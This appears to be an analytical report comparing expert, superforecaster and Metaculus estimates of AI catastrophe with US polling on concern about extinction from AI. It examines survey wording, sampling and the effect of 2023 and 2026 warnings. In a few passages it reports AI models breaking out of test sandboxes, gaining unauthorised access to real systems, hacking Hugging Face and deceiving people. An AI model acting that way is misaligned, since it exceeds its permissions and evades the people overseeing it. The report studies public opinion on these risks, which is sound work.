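The write-up gives no unconditional median, but the two conditional medians limit what it could be. An expert who thinks faster progress is more dangerous should have an overall estimate between their own slow-progress and rapid-progress estimates. If this is true of every expert on the panel, the median overall estimate must lie between the two conditional medians, which are 2% and 10% for 2100.

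The XPT experts' 12% is above that range. Taken at face value, the comparison shows that expert estimates of an AI catastrophe have fallen since 2022, even though AI has advanced a great deal.

The difference is more likely to come from who was surveyed than from experts changing their minds. The XPT's experts had joined a tournament about threats to humanity and probably took those threats unusually seriously. LEAP's 339 experts answer questions on topics ranging from electricity use to AI companionship (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The wording may also have mattered, because LEAP asked about catastrophes "directly caused by AI". Some panelists argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. An expert who expects AI to help start a nuclear war might have counted that in one survey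 but not the other.

The panel's estimates vary with the pace of AI progress. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%.

The write-up does not report superforecasters' medians for catastrophe, which could have been compared with their 2.13% in the XPT. It does report their forecasts for a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance and the median expert 62%. In the XPT, superforecasters' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was less than a fifth of the experts'. The two groups may now agree that AI will do serious damage and still disagree about whether it could kill hundreds of millions of people. Some LEAP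 forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything on that scale could happen.

LEAP has only recently begun repeating questions to its panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes wave 8, which covered AI's overall impact and the timing of AGI, as the first in which the panel updated its answer to an earlier question, one from the summer of 2025. There are no earlier LEAP estimates to compare with the catastrophe estimates from wave 9.

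### Metaculus on extinction by 2100

Metaculus has the longest record on a single question about extinction, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* The question has been open since November 2017 and covers every cause, from asteroids to AI.

| Date | Median |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | 1% |
| About 2021 | 1% |
| March 2024 | 2% |
| January 2025 | 1% |
| October 2025 | 1% |

The two oldest readings come from *Fixed typos*, an edit to a database of forecasts, which also records means of 8% and 7%. As in the AI Impacts survey, a minority gave very high estimates. In January 2025, the range given with the median was 0.1% to 8%. By October, about 1,800 people had answered the question.

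The Metaculus estimate for extinction has varied between 0.3% and 2%, which is a large range in relative terms but less than two percentage points, and the readings do not climb over time. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, recorded the 0.3% figure some time after the XPT. Grace and colleagues note that Metaculus users brought their median date for AGI forward from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025. Yet their estimate for extinction was 1% at the end of that period.

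*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) gives a 5% probability of "extinction (or almost extinction)" as of March 2026, with about three percentage points of it from AI. This is five times the estimate from six months earlier, but the difference does not show that forecasters became more worried. The newer figure includes near-extinction and comes from Possible Worlds Tree, a website that displays a different set of Metaculus forecasts.

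Those forecasts belong to Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, in which users estimate the steps towards a disaster separately. The steps for AI are the chance that the world's population falls by at least 10% within five years before 2100 (33% in October 2025), the chance that AI is to blame if a global catastrophe happens (25% in June 2026), and the chance that an AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of people (30% in 2025, according to Metaculus). Multiplying them gives

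$$0.33 \times 0.25 \times 0.30 \approx 2.5\%,$$

which is close to the three points from AI. A 95% fall in population would leave about 400 million people alive. That would be an almost unimaginable disaster, but it is not extinction, and the 5% can't extend the line of 1% readings.

Whether the Ragnarök figure has risen depends on the starting point. In the forum post, the series implied a 3.66% chance of a 95% fall in population using the "Metaculus prediction" and 12.16% using the "community prediction", which combined the same users' forecasts differently. The move to 5% is a modest rise from the first figure but a steep fall from the second. The numbers for AI alone have the same problem. Hadshar and the institute listed a Metaculus estimate of 3.99% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the first two steps above now multiply to about 8%. The apparent doubling may partly reflect a different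 way of combining forecasts, because the older number was probably a "Metaculus prediction", since it fits the 3.66% much better than the 12.16%.

Only one Metaculus question isolates AI's share of the risk. In 2024, users gave a 30% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. By June 2026, after two years of rapid progress in AI, their estimate had fallen slightly to 25%. The number of forecasters rose from 384 to 468 over the same period.

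The median moved the other way on *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, a Metaculus question written by the user will_aldred. In 2024 the median was 1% and the mean 13.2%, from 70 forecasters. By October 2025 the median had risen to 2%, from 142 forecasters. Because the number of forecasters had also roughly doubled, the rise may simply reflect newcomers who were more pessimistic than those who forecast first.

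These estimates are hard to reconcile. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, and a 1% chance that humans would go extinct from any cause. Both could be right only if the chance of AI leaving a few thousand survivors were about as high as the chance of any cause leaving none. The mismatch more likely arose because only 76 people answered the question about AI. A difference of one percentage point between Metaculus questions, or between two dates on a question with few forecasters, is therefore too small to show that forecasters have changed their minds.

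### Which questions anyone repeated after 2023

Only Metaculus has published more than one estimate for the same question on extinction or catastrophe since the end of 2023. The other expert figures are one-time estimates from different groups.

| Series | Who answered | Readings | Published repeat after 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, "extremely bad" outcomes | AI researchers | 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023 | No |
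| XPT, AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI experts | 12% in 2022 | No |
| LEAP, AI catastrophe by 2100 | Experts | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid, in 2026 | No |
| Metaculus, extinction by 2100 | Website users | 1% in 2019, 2% in March 2024, 1% in October 2025 | Yes |
| Metaculus, AI as the cause of a global catastrophe | Website users | 30% in 2024, 25% in June 2026 | Yes |
| Metaculus, extinction within five years of AGI | Website users | 1% in 2024, 2% in October 2025 | Yes |

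The researchers' 5% from 2023 is not directly comparable with the LEAP experts' 2% to 10% from 2026. The researchers were judging extinction or permanent disempowerment with no deadline, while the LEAP experts were judging mass death by 2100. A person could reasonably give very different answers to the two questions. The similar figures are not good evidence that estimates held steady, nor is the XPT's higher 12% good evidence that they fell.

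The claim that AI researchers' estimates have barely moved since 2023 is untested. The surveys support only the narrower claim that the median didn't change between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Metaculus forecasts were roughly flat up to October 2025 on extinction and up to June 2026 on AI's share of the risk, though anyone can join Metaculus and the group of forecasters keeps changing.

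The dates also weaken any comparison between experts and the public in late 2026. The polls that suggest a new high in American concern are from September, after AI industry leaders began issuing public warnings, while the latest expert estimates are from June. Experts may have reacted to the same events as the public, but no published survey has yet measured whether they did.

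## The view that the gap comes from asking different questions

Public concern and expert estimates may have diverged only because the public and experts were asked different questions. Concern can reflect how much people have been thinking about an outcome, as well as how likely and how bad they think it is. If AI is in the news every week, people could become more concerned without thinking extinction is any more likely than before. The gap would then not reflect a new disagreement with experts.

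### How concern can rise while the median stays still

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 30 put the risk of extinction from AI at 10% and 70 put it at 1%. Those with estimates above 5% tell pollsters they are concerned. Then 15 of the 70 raise their estimates to 6%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concern share | 30% | 45% |
| Median estimate | 1% | 1% |
| Mean estimate | 3.7% | 4.45% |

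A pollster would correctly report that concern had risen by half, while a forecasting organisation that publishes medians would correctly report no change in the median, because 55 of the 100 people still answer 1%.

Fifteen people in this example changed their estimates, but concern can also rise when nobody does. Suppose 30 people put the risk at 10%, 15 put it at 4% and 55 put it at 1%. If people call themselves concerned when their estimate is above 5%, only the 30 are concerned. After months of news about AI, that threshold falls to 3%. The concern share rises to 45% again, though no estimate has changed. A pollster who asks only about concern can't tell whether estimates rose or the threshold fell.

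Rising estimates can only have this effect up to a point. If everyone uses the same 5% threshold and more than half give estimates above it, the median must be above 5% too. A falling threshold has no such limit, because with a threshold of 0.5%, all 100 people would be concerned and the median would still be 1%.

### What people mean by "concerned"

Elsey and Moss (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, criticised YouGov's wording soon after the first results came out. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, they noted that respondents could be reporting how likely they thought extinction was, how concerning it would be if it happened, how anxious they felt about it, or some mixture of these.

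They ran their own poll that April to measure worry separately from perceived likelihood. They recruited 2,444 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They modelled how answers varied with characteristics such as age, education and party, and used the model to estimate how all US adults would answer.

When asked how much they worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, 72% of respondents said only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot or more. Most of the people who expressed concern about extinction in YouGov's polling that month were probably answering a question about something they seldom thought about. Rethink Priorities pointed out that YouGov's figures could give the impression that nearly half the country was actively worrying about extinction.

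In Rethink Priorities' survey, only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for 50 years. In YouGov's poll, 44% thought extinction was likely, but the question had no deadline, so people could have been thinking of the distant future. The answer scales also differed. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely" as an answer below "moderately likely", and someone who chose it might well have chosen "somewhat likely" in YouGov's poll.

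Elsey and Moss also found that expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted daily worry better than believing that AI might cause extinction within 50 years. If answers to YouGov's question work the same way, the share of people who are concerned could rise because people dislike AI more, perhaps over jobs or deepfakes, even if their beliefs about extinction don't change. The comparison is loose because the worry question covered all of AI's negative effects, while YouGov's covers only extinction.

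Believing that extinction is likely also seems to have little effect on people's political priorities. In Jain's poll of registered voters, 25% called extinction from AI likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. About 2% called it likely and ranked AI in their top two, which is 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, between 5% and 6% ranked AI that high. The difference between the two groups may be due entirely to rounding.

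### What changed when YouGov rewrote its poll

YouGov tested its own question within days of first asking it. In the poll of 3 April 2023, people reached the extinction question after two others about AI. One asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence. The other asked about a pause in AI development and quoted an open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics on social media and in the press gave YouGov feedback on the poll, and it made several changes for a second one on 7 to 11 April:

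- It dropped the question about human intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the extinction questions.
- It began by asking how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years, and how concerned people were about that, whatever the cause.
- It asked about eight other possible causes of extinction alongside AI.
- It asked how likely AI was to end humanity before asking about concern, and put the concern question only to people who had not called it impossible.

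The share of people concerned was again 46%, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. This suggests that the original result didn't depend much on the alarming questions before it, but YouGov changed several things at once, and some of the effects may have cancelled out. Removing the 10% who called extinction by AI impossible could only lower the share, while opening with questions about the end of humanity may have raised it.

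The second poll also gave clear evidence that concern doesn't follow the rules of probability. Before the poll named any cause, 43% of respondents were concerned about the human race coming to an end. Later, 66% of the same people were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Extinction by nuclear weapons is one way for the human race to end, so anyone concerned about it should have been concerned about extinction in general. At least 23% of respondents were concerned about the first but not the second. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the common mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it.

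The same mistake may explain why, in early 2026, slightly fewer Americans were concerned about any technology ending the human race than about AI alone doing so, though the difference could be chance. In the poll about any technology, YouGov found that 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned, close to the national figure of 41%. Working in technology therefore seems to make little difference to how people answer.

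Probability questions can also produce inconsistent answers. AI researchers gave a higher median for extinction from loss of control over AI than for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the general category includes the specific one. So asking the public for probabilities would remove the ambiguity of "concerned" but would not make the answers consistent.

### What the public says when asked for odds

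If the public looks more alarmed than experts only because pollsters ask about concern, the two groups' probability estimates should be close. The evidence on this is mixed.

*US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023) describes a June 2023 poll in which Elsey and Moss asked Americans for a numerical estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. The CAIS statement, a one-sentence warning from the Center for AI Safety signed by many AI researchers and executives, said that reducing this risk should be a global priority. According to Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, the public's median estimate for extinction from AI this century was 15% and the mean was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%.

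That median was three times the 5% that AI researchers gave four months later for a broader outcome. Both groups gave probabilities, so the type of question can't explain the difference.

An earlier survey gave a much lower figure. In 2022, alongside the XPT, the organisers put some of the tournament's questions to 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, according to Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%, between the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. It may have been so much lower than the 15% a year later because graduates aren't typical adults, because ChatGPT had not yet come out, or because the two surveys presented the question differently.

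*Public opinion about existential risk*, an online study of 395 people in the United States, found median estimates of 1%, 5% and 20% for human extinction from any cause within 50, 100 and 500 years. The 100-year figure matches the XPT graduates' 5% for any cause by 2100. Rethink Priorities' 15% for AI alone is three times as high, so it may be the outlier.

The XPT's organisers then found that the form of the question could matter far more than who answered it. In a follow-up, they showed people from the same group ten examples of chances written as odds, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of each disaster.

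| Outcome by 2100 | Median, asked as a percentage | Median, asked as 1 in X |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

For AI, the second answer is 600,000 times smaller than the first. People asked for a percentage tend to give a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. The examples may also have lowered the answers, since some were for very rare events. The follow-up shows that many people had no settled number in mind, but it changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

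Experts who had already thought about the risk may be harder to sway, and superforecasters are used to working with small probabilities. But the follow-up covered only the public, so we don't know how far the experts' 3% would have fallen if the organisers had asked for odds.

The tournament's organisers describe a more general problem in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. People usually treat a tiny chance as zero, but when asked to think about it, they treat it as much bigger than it is. The organisers call this a "Heisenberg effect", after the idea in physics that measuring something disturbs it.

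This effect is a problem for the claim that concern can rise while probability estimates stay the same. If thinking about a small risk makes it seem larger, heavy news coverage should raise people's probability estimates as well as their concern. These findings give some reason to doubt the threshold example's assumption that attention affects only the threshold.

### The public's forecast of a smaller disaster

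The public is not more pessimistic than experts about every aspect of AI. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked members of the public about the smaller AI disaster, one that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

| Group | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Public | 35% |
| Experts | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 70% |

The public's estimate was by far the lowest of the three, but it would have been the highest if the public simply thought AI more dangerous than experts do. Experts and superforecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Many members of the public may not have considered these possibilities.

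The institute's write-up gives no public estimate for an AI catastrophe, so these figures can't show whether experts would also give the higher estimate for a far larger disaster. They may well not. The experts' median for a catastrophe by 2050, even if AI progress is rapid, was 5%, about a twelfth of their estimate for the smaller event. The public's 15% for extinction in 2023 was nearly half of its 35% for an event that might kill 50 people. The two public figures come from different samples, years and deadlines, but they suggest that the public's estimates fall much less steeply than the experts' as the disaster gets bigger. The public could therefore be less worried than experts about AI accidents but more worried about extinction.

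### Why ambiguity alone cannot produce a trend

The main objection to this view is that YouGov's question was just as ambiguous in late 2024, when concern was at its lowest, as in April 2023 or April 2026. A constant ambiguity can't explain why concern fell by ten points and then recovered. The change must have come from people's estimates, their threshold for calling themselves concerned, the sample, or the rest of the survey.

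The rest of a survey can affect answers to a question even when its wording stays the same. YouGov's two April 2023 polls, taken about a week apart, included an identically worded question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 69% in the first and 61% in the second. YouGov noted that the first poll came shortly after the open letter's release, but the question had also moved to a different place in the survey. Only about a third of the second sample saw this version, so the margin of error on its result is at least five points, and part of the drop could be chance. A shift of that size in a week is a reason not to read too much into small movements in the extinction series, but it can't easily explain a ten-point fall followed by a recovery over several polls.

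If the gap came from comparing a share with a median, measuring both groups with shares should shrink it, but for 2022 to 2023 this makes it grow. The share of AI researchers who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance fell by ten points, while the share of Britons who picked AI as a likely cause of extinction rose by ten points in 2023. The medians did not show these opposite movements. The questions and countries differ, and no similar comparison is possible for later years.

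The other way is to compare medians for both, which requires asking the public for the same probability more than once. No pollster seems to have published such a series for extinction from AI. In its October 2024 report on British attitudes to AI risk, Rethink Priorities (2024) still cited the 15% from 2023 as the American figure and described the public's level of concern as unclear.

The closest substitute is the pair of likelihood questions from April 2023 and October 2025. The share of Americans who thought AI likely to wipe out or destroy humanity was 44% in the first poll and 53% in the second, by Yahoo/YouGov (2025). A real nine-point rise in perceived likelihood would count against the view. But in 2025 the "likely" and "unlikely" answers add up to 100%, so the published figures leave nobody undecided. In 2023, 16% to 19% of respondents were unsure when asked whether humanity would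 end within a decade or a millennium. If a similar share were unsure about AI, then among people with an opinion the 2023 figure was

$$\frac{44}{100-16} \approx 52\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{44}{100-19} \approx 54\%.$$

On that assumption, the whole rise disappears, and the public's sense of how likely AI is to end humanity may have been about the same in late 2025 as in spring 2023.

The 2025 answers are also hard to take literally. Only 47% of respondents expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so at least 6% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity without calling its effect mostly negative. 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 24% called both likely. When people agree with predictions this freely, a change of a few points is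 weak evidence about their beliefs.

The rise in concern about extinction in 2025 is another hint that people can become more concerned about AI without expecting more harm from it. As concern rose between March and June, YouGov found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell. But the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose in the same months, so at least some expectations got worse.

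LEAP is the most likely source of better evidence, because the Forecasting Research Institute already asks experts and the public for the same probabilities. If it repeated the harm-event question and the public's estimate stayed at 35% while the share of people who tell YouGov they are concerned rose, that would be the first direct support for the view. If the public's estimate rose and the experts' did not, their beliefs about AI would have diverged, whatever each group means by "concerned".

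## The view that the public responded to warnings and news

On this view, public concern depends on how many warnings people hear and who gives them. Few people can judge for themselves whether a future AI system could escape human control, but most can notice who is worried about it. When people who build the technology warn that it could kill everyone, outsiders have good reason to worry more, as airline passengers would if a mechanic refused to board. Expert estimates hardly move because experts have known the arguments for years.

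### Why a warning could move the public but not experts

Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, which is odds of 2 to 98. A researcher then resigns from an AI company and warns that the technology could kill everyone. If such a warning is five times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by five:

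$$\frac{2}{98} \times 5 = \frac{10}{98}.$$

The new odds equal a probability of about 9%. A colleague who already knew about the researcher's fears learns nothing from the resignation, so they have no reason to change their estimate. The same warning can therefore raise the public's estimates without changing the experts', and both groups would be reacting sensibly.

The factor of five is the weak point, because AI companies might talk about extinction to advertise the power of their products. If so, they would do it whether or not the danger was real, and their warnings should change nobody's mind. Most Americans don't seem to see the warnings that way. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 26% of respondents to Politico's September poll thought AI leaders were issuing them as a marketing stunt. In the same month, the Quinnipiac University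 Poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people evidently distrust these leaders without dismissing what they say about the danger.

The public also hears mostly from insiders who choose to speak out, and they are probably more worried than their colleagues. The median AI researcher in 2023 put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%, with no deadline. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Someone who relies on the most quoted insiders could end up more worried than the typical insider. Warnings can also become more prominent without any insider's estimate having risen, which would produce the gap between polls and expert medians.

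The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that AI's recent advances don't show that it can keep improving itself without human help, and calls predictions that it will soon kill everyone irresponsible. If Klainerman is right, people who deferred to worried insiders were misinformed, though their reasoning was sensible.

### The warnings of 2023 and 2026

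The first cluster of warnings came in spring 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, so people could sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

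The second burst built up over the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development.

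The warnings reached a far larger audience on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Klainerman reports more than 170 million views within days. Views include repeat visits and readers outside the United States, so neither figure shows how many Americans saw the posts.

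Coxon's former colleagues supported him in public. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger's reply from the next day, which included the 10% estimate and the admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for making sure a superintelligence acts as people intend. Within days Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing AI development. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed the call.

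Other news makes the effect of these warnings hard to isolate. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Someone who became more worried that week may have been reacting to what AI could now do. President Trump also opposed the warnings, arguing that slowing down would give China an advantage, so Americans who follow his lead heard a different message.

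### How closely concern has followed the warnings

If warnings drive concern, concern should rise when warnings are frequent and prominent, and fall or hold steady when they are not. YouGov's extinction question can be used to test this over the longest period. The last row of the table uses the rough estimate of 48% to 55% for national concern in YouGov's September 2026 results.

| Period | Prominent warnings | Change in concern share | Does it fit? |
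|---|---|---|---|
| April to November 2023 | Extinction statement | −3 | Only if a rise had already faded |
| November 2023 to late 2024 | Some resignations, no burst | −7 | Yes |
| March to June 2025 | No burst | +6 | No |
| June 2025 to April 2026 | A bestselling book on extinction from AI | +2 | Unclear, within sampling error |
| April to September 2026 | July letter, perhaps the September warnings | About +3 to +10 | Yes |

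The effect of the first open letter is unknown, because YouGov first asked the question 12 days after its publication. The extinction statement is a better test, and it counts against the view. It was the largest joint warning of extinction by leading researchers and company heads up to then, yet YouGov found slightly less concern that November than in April. YouGov did not ask the question between those months, so concern could have jumped in June and faded by the autumn. But an effect that disappears within six months would not explain a lasting rise.

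In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% endorsed the exact wording of the statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). *Poll* (2023), a news item from the radio station WIOD that probably describes the same survey, reports that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Agreeing that a risk deserves attention takes less conviction than feeling concerned about it, and neither result shows that anyone had changed their mind.

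A broader question did show a large change. America's New Majority Project's *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise* describes a Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 38% in December 2022. The later survey is almost certainly Pew's from August 2023. Both warnings came between the two surveys, but ChatGPT also became a mass product in that period. Pew's question covers every kind of worry about AI, so worries about homework or jobs may account for much of the 14-point rise.

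The fall in concern during 2024 fits the view better, since people may have thought less about AI extinction without another burst of warnings. But warnings continued. Huamani notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already lost prominent staff over safety before Coxon left. One of them, Jan Leike, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and publicly criticised its attention to safety. Testing the view properly would require comparing the polls with a monthly count of warnings or news stories. Without that count, it is too easy to infer from a fall in concern that the news was quiet.

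Exposure to warnings may have raised concern even when concern was at its lowest. MarketingProfs reports that in the late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. People who follow AI closely will have come across more warnings, but they may also be younger or use AI more, and both groups were more concerned in 2023.

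The recovery in 2025 is the hardest part of the series to explain on this view. YouGov recorded it between March and June, two years after the first burst and a year before the second. By April 2026, months before the July letter, concern was nine points above its 2024 low. If concern reached 48% to 55% that September, it had risen 12 to 19 points from the low, and about half to three-quarters of that rise came before the second burst. The warnings of 2026 could explain at most the remaining three to ten points.

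### Before and after September 2026

Whether those warnings could explain even that much depends on when YouGov conducted its interviews. Its article on liberals' growing fear of extinction came out in mid-September. If the interviews took place before 8 September, Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei could not have influenced the result, and only the July letter and the summer's security incidents could have contributed.

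The fieldwork dates are unclear, but YouGov's article numbers are a clue. The American article (55558) falls between one about a poll of 28 to 31 August (55476) and YouGov's article on British opinion after a week of warnings (55587). If the numbers follow the order in which staff start work on articles, the American article was under way before the British one. Interviews quite possibly took place before 8 September, though the numbering doesn't prove it.

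Several polls certainly came after Coxon's resignation. YouGov conducted one from 18 to 21 September and reported it under a headline saying concerns were "rising quickly". The headline implies a comparison with an earlier poll, but the article's summary says only that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in September. It therefore doesn't show how large the rise was, or whether it began before 8 September. On 22 September, Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported a record level of anxiety. Both articles describe worry about AI in general, so neither is direct evidence of concern about extinction.

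Other polls found less change. Quinnipiac's respondents were about as likely in September as in March to expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. This result could still fit the view, because Coxon and Hubinger were talking about superintelligence, not the chatbots people use today.

Opinion on the speed of AI development also seems to have been largely settled before September. In a poll of 9 to 11 May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported 64% in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. The two pollsters recruit people differently, so the lower figure doesn't mean that Americans had become less worried, but it is hard to reconcile with a surge of alarm. A large majority already wanted AI to slow down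 four months before Amodei, Musk and Altman backed the idea.

### A warning compared with a real incident

Polls taken at different times can't separate the effect of a warning from everything else in the news. A more direct method is to show people a warning and record how they react. The research firm Engagious did this with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a script as they listen.

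Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests. The first, on 28 and 29 July, used a script with the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of a real incident. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and engaged in deception. Engagious reports that the account had a sizable persuasive effect and that participants stopped regarding catastrophic risks as implausible scaremongering. It worked with both conservatives and liberals.

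The result only partly supports the view. Liberals responded to insiders' warnings, and they were also the group whose concern about extinction rose in YouGov's polls. But if a concrete event persuades more people than a company head does, the public may be judging the evidence for itself more than the view implies. Commentators at The Argument similarly suggested that opinion can move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real. For example, they noted that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has already arrived.

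Most participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident before their session, even though it had happened weeks earlier. The incident therefore can't have done much to raise national concern by mid-August. Coxon's posts may have mattered partly because they brought news of such incidents to people who had missed it.

These tests are weak evidence about the size of any effect. Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores, and focus groups are rarely large enough to represent a country. It also changed more than the source of the warning between rounds. In the second script, it acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. Engagious was looking for the most persuasive case for regulation, and it measured reactions during a session, not what people believed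 a month later. It also did not test a warning from an employee who had resigned in protest, which people might trust more than one from a company head.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed the audience before and after a public event at Harvard University. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

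Both surveys used almost the same question about extinction or permanent disempowerment that Grace and colleagues had asked AI researchers, but added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40% to 60%. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of them.

The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not move at all. The size of the change depended on how much they said they had already known about the subject:

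| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern fits the view, since newcomers would learn something and experts would hear what they already know. All the groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not just catching up with better-informed people. However, the result for experts depends on two people who lowered their estimates, and the experts were self-described. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just learned a lot might have underestimated how much they knew before, which would exaggerate the pattern.

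The audience was also very different from the general public. People who come to hear about a book with that title are unusually interested in the subject, and half of the matched group already put the risk at 40% or more. Before the event, 93% agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70% of US voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Some people may have raised their answers because they felt they were expected to. Soares, a committed advocate of the position he presented, was also one of the two people who ran the study.

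The size of the effect still helps show what a warning could do. The event, an hour of argument with the speaker in the room, raised the share of people who put the risk at 40% or more by eight percentage points, from 57% to 65%. The warnings of 2026 would have had to persuade between 3% and 10% of Americans to account for the whole rise in concern since April. A social media post gives people much less exposure to the argument than an hour's discussion, but millions of people saw several such posts along with days of news coverage, and most of them were new to the subject.

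According to this view, people who can't assess the reasons for concern rely on who is worried. The Harvard event tested something slightly different, because Soares and Kestin gave the audience reasons. The result shows that people with little background can respond to the arguments themselves.

### Whether the concern will last

Concern that comes from the news may disappear when coverage shifts to other topics. YouGov's series partly supports this, since concern fell by ten points in the 20 months after the open letter of 2023. The pace of the fall fits less well, because memories of a news story tend to fade fastest at first, while concern fell by about 0.4 points a month until November 2023 and about 0.6 points a month over the following year. But the difference is within sampling error, and the extinction statement may have slowed the early decline by renewing attention.

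Pew's broader measure did not fall in the same way, and in June 2026 it was about the same as in the summer of 2023. Concern about extinction has therefore varied more than general unease about AI. That would make sense if using AI reminds people of its everyday effects, but they think about extinction mainly when someone in the news brings it up.

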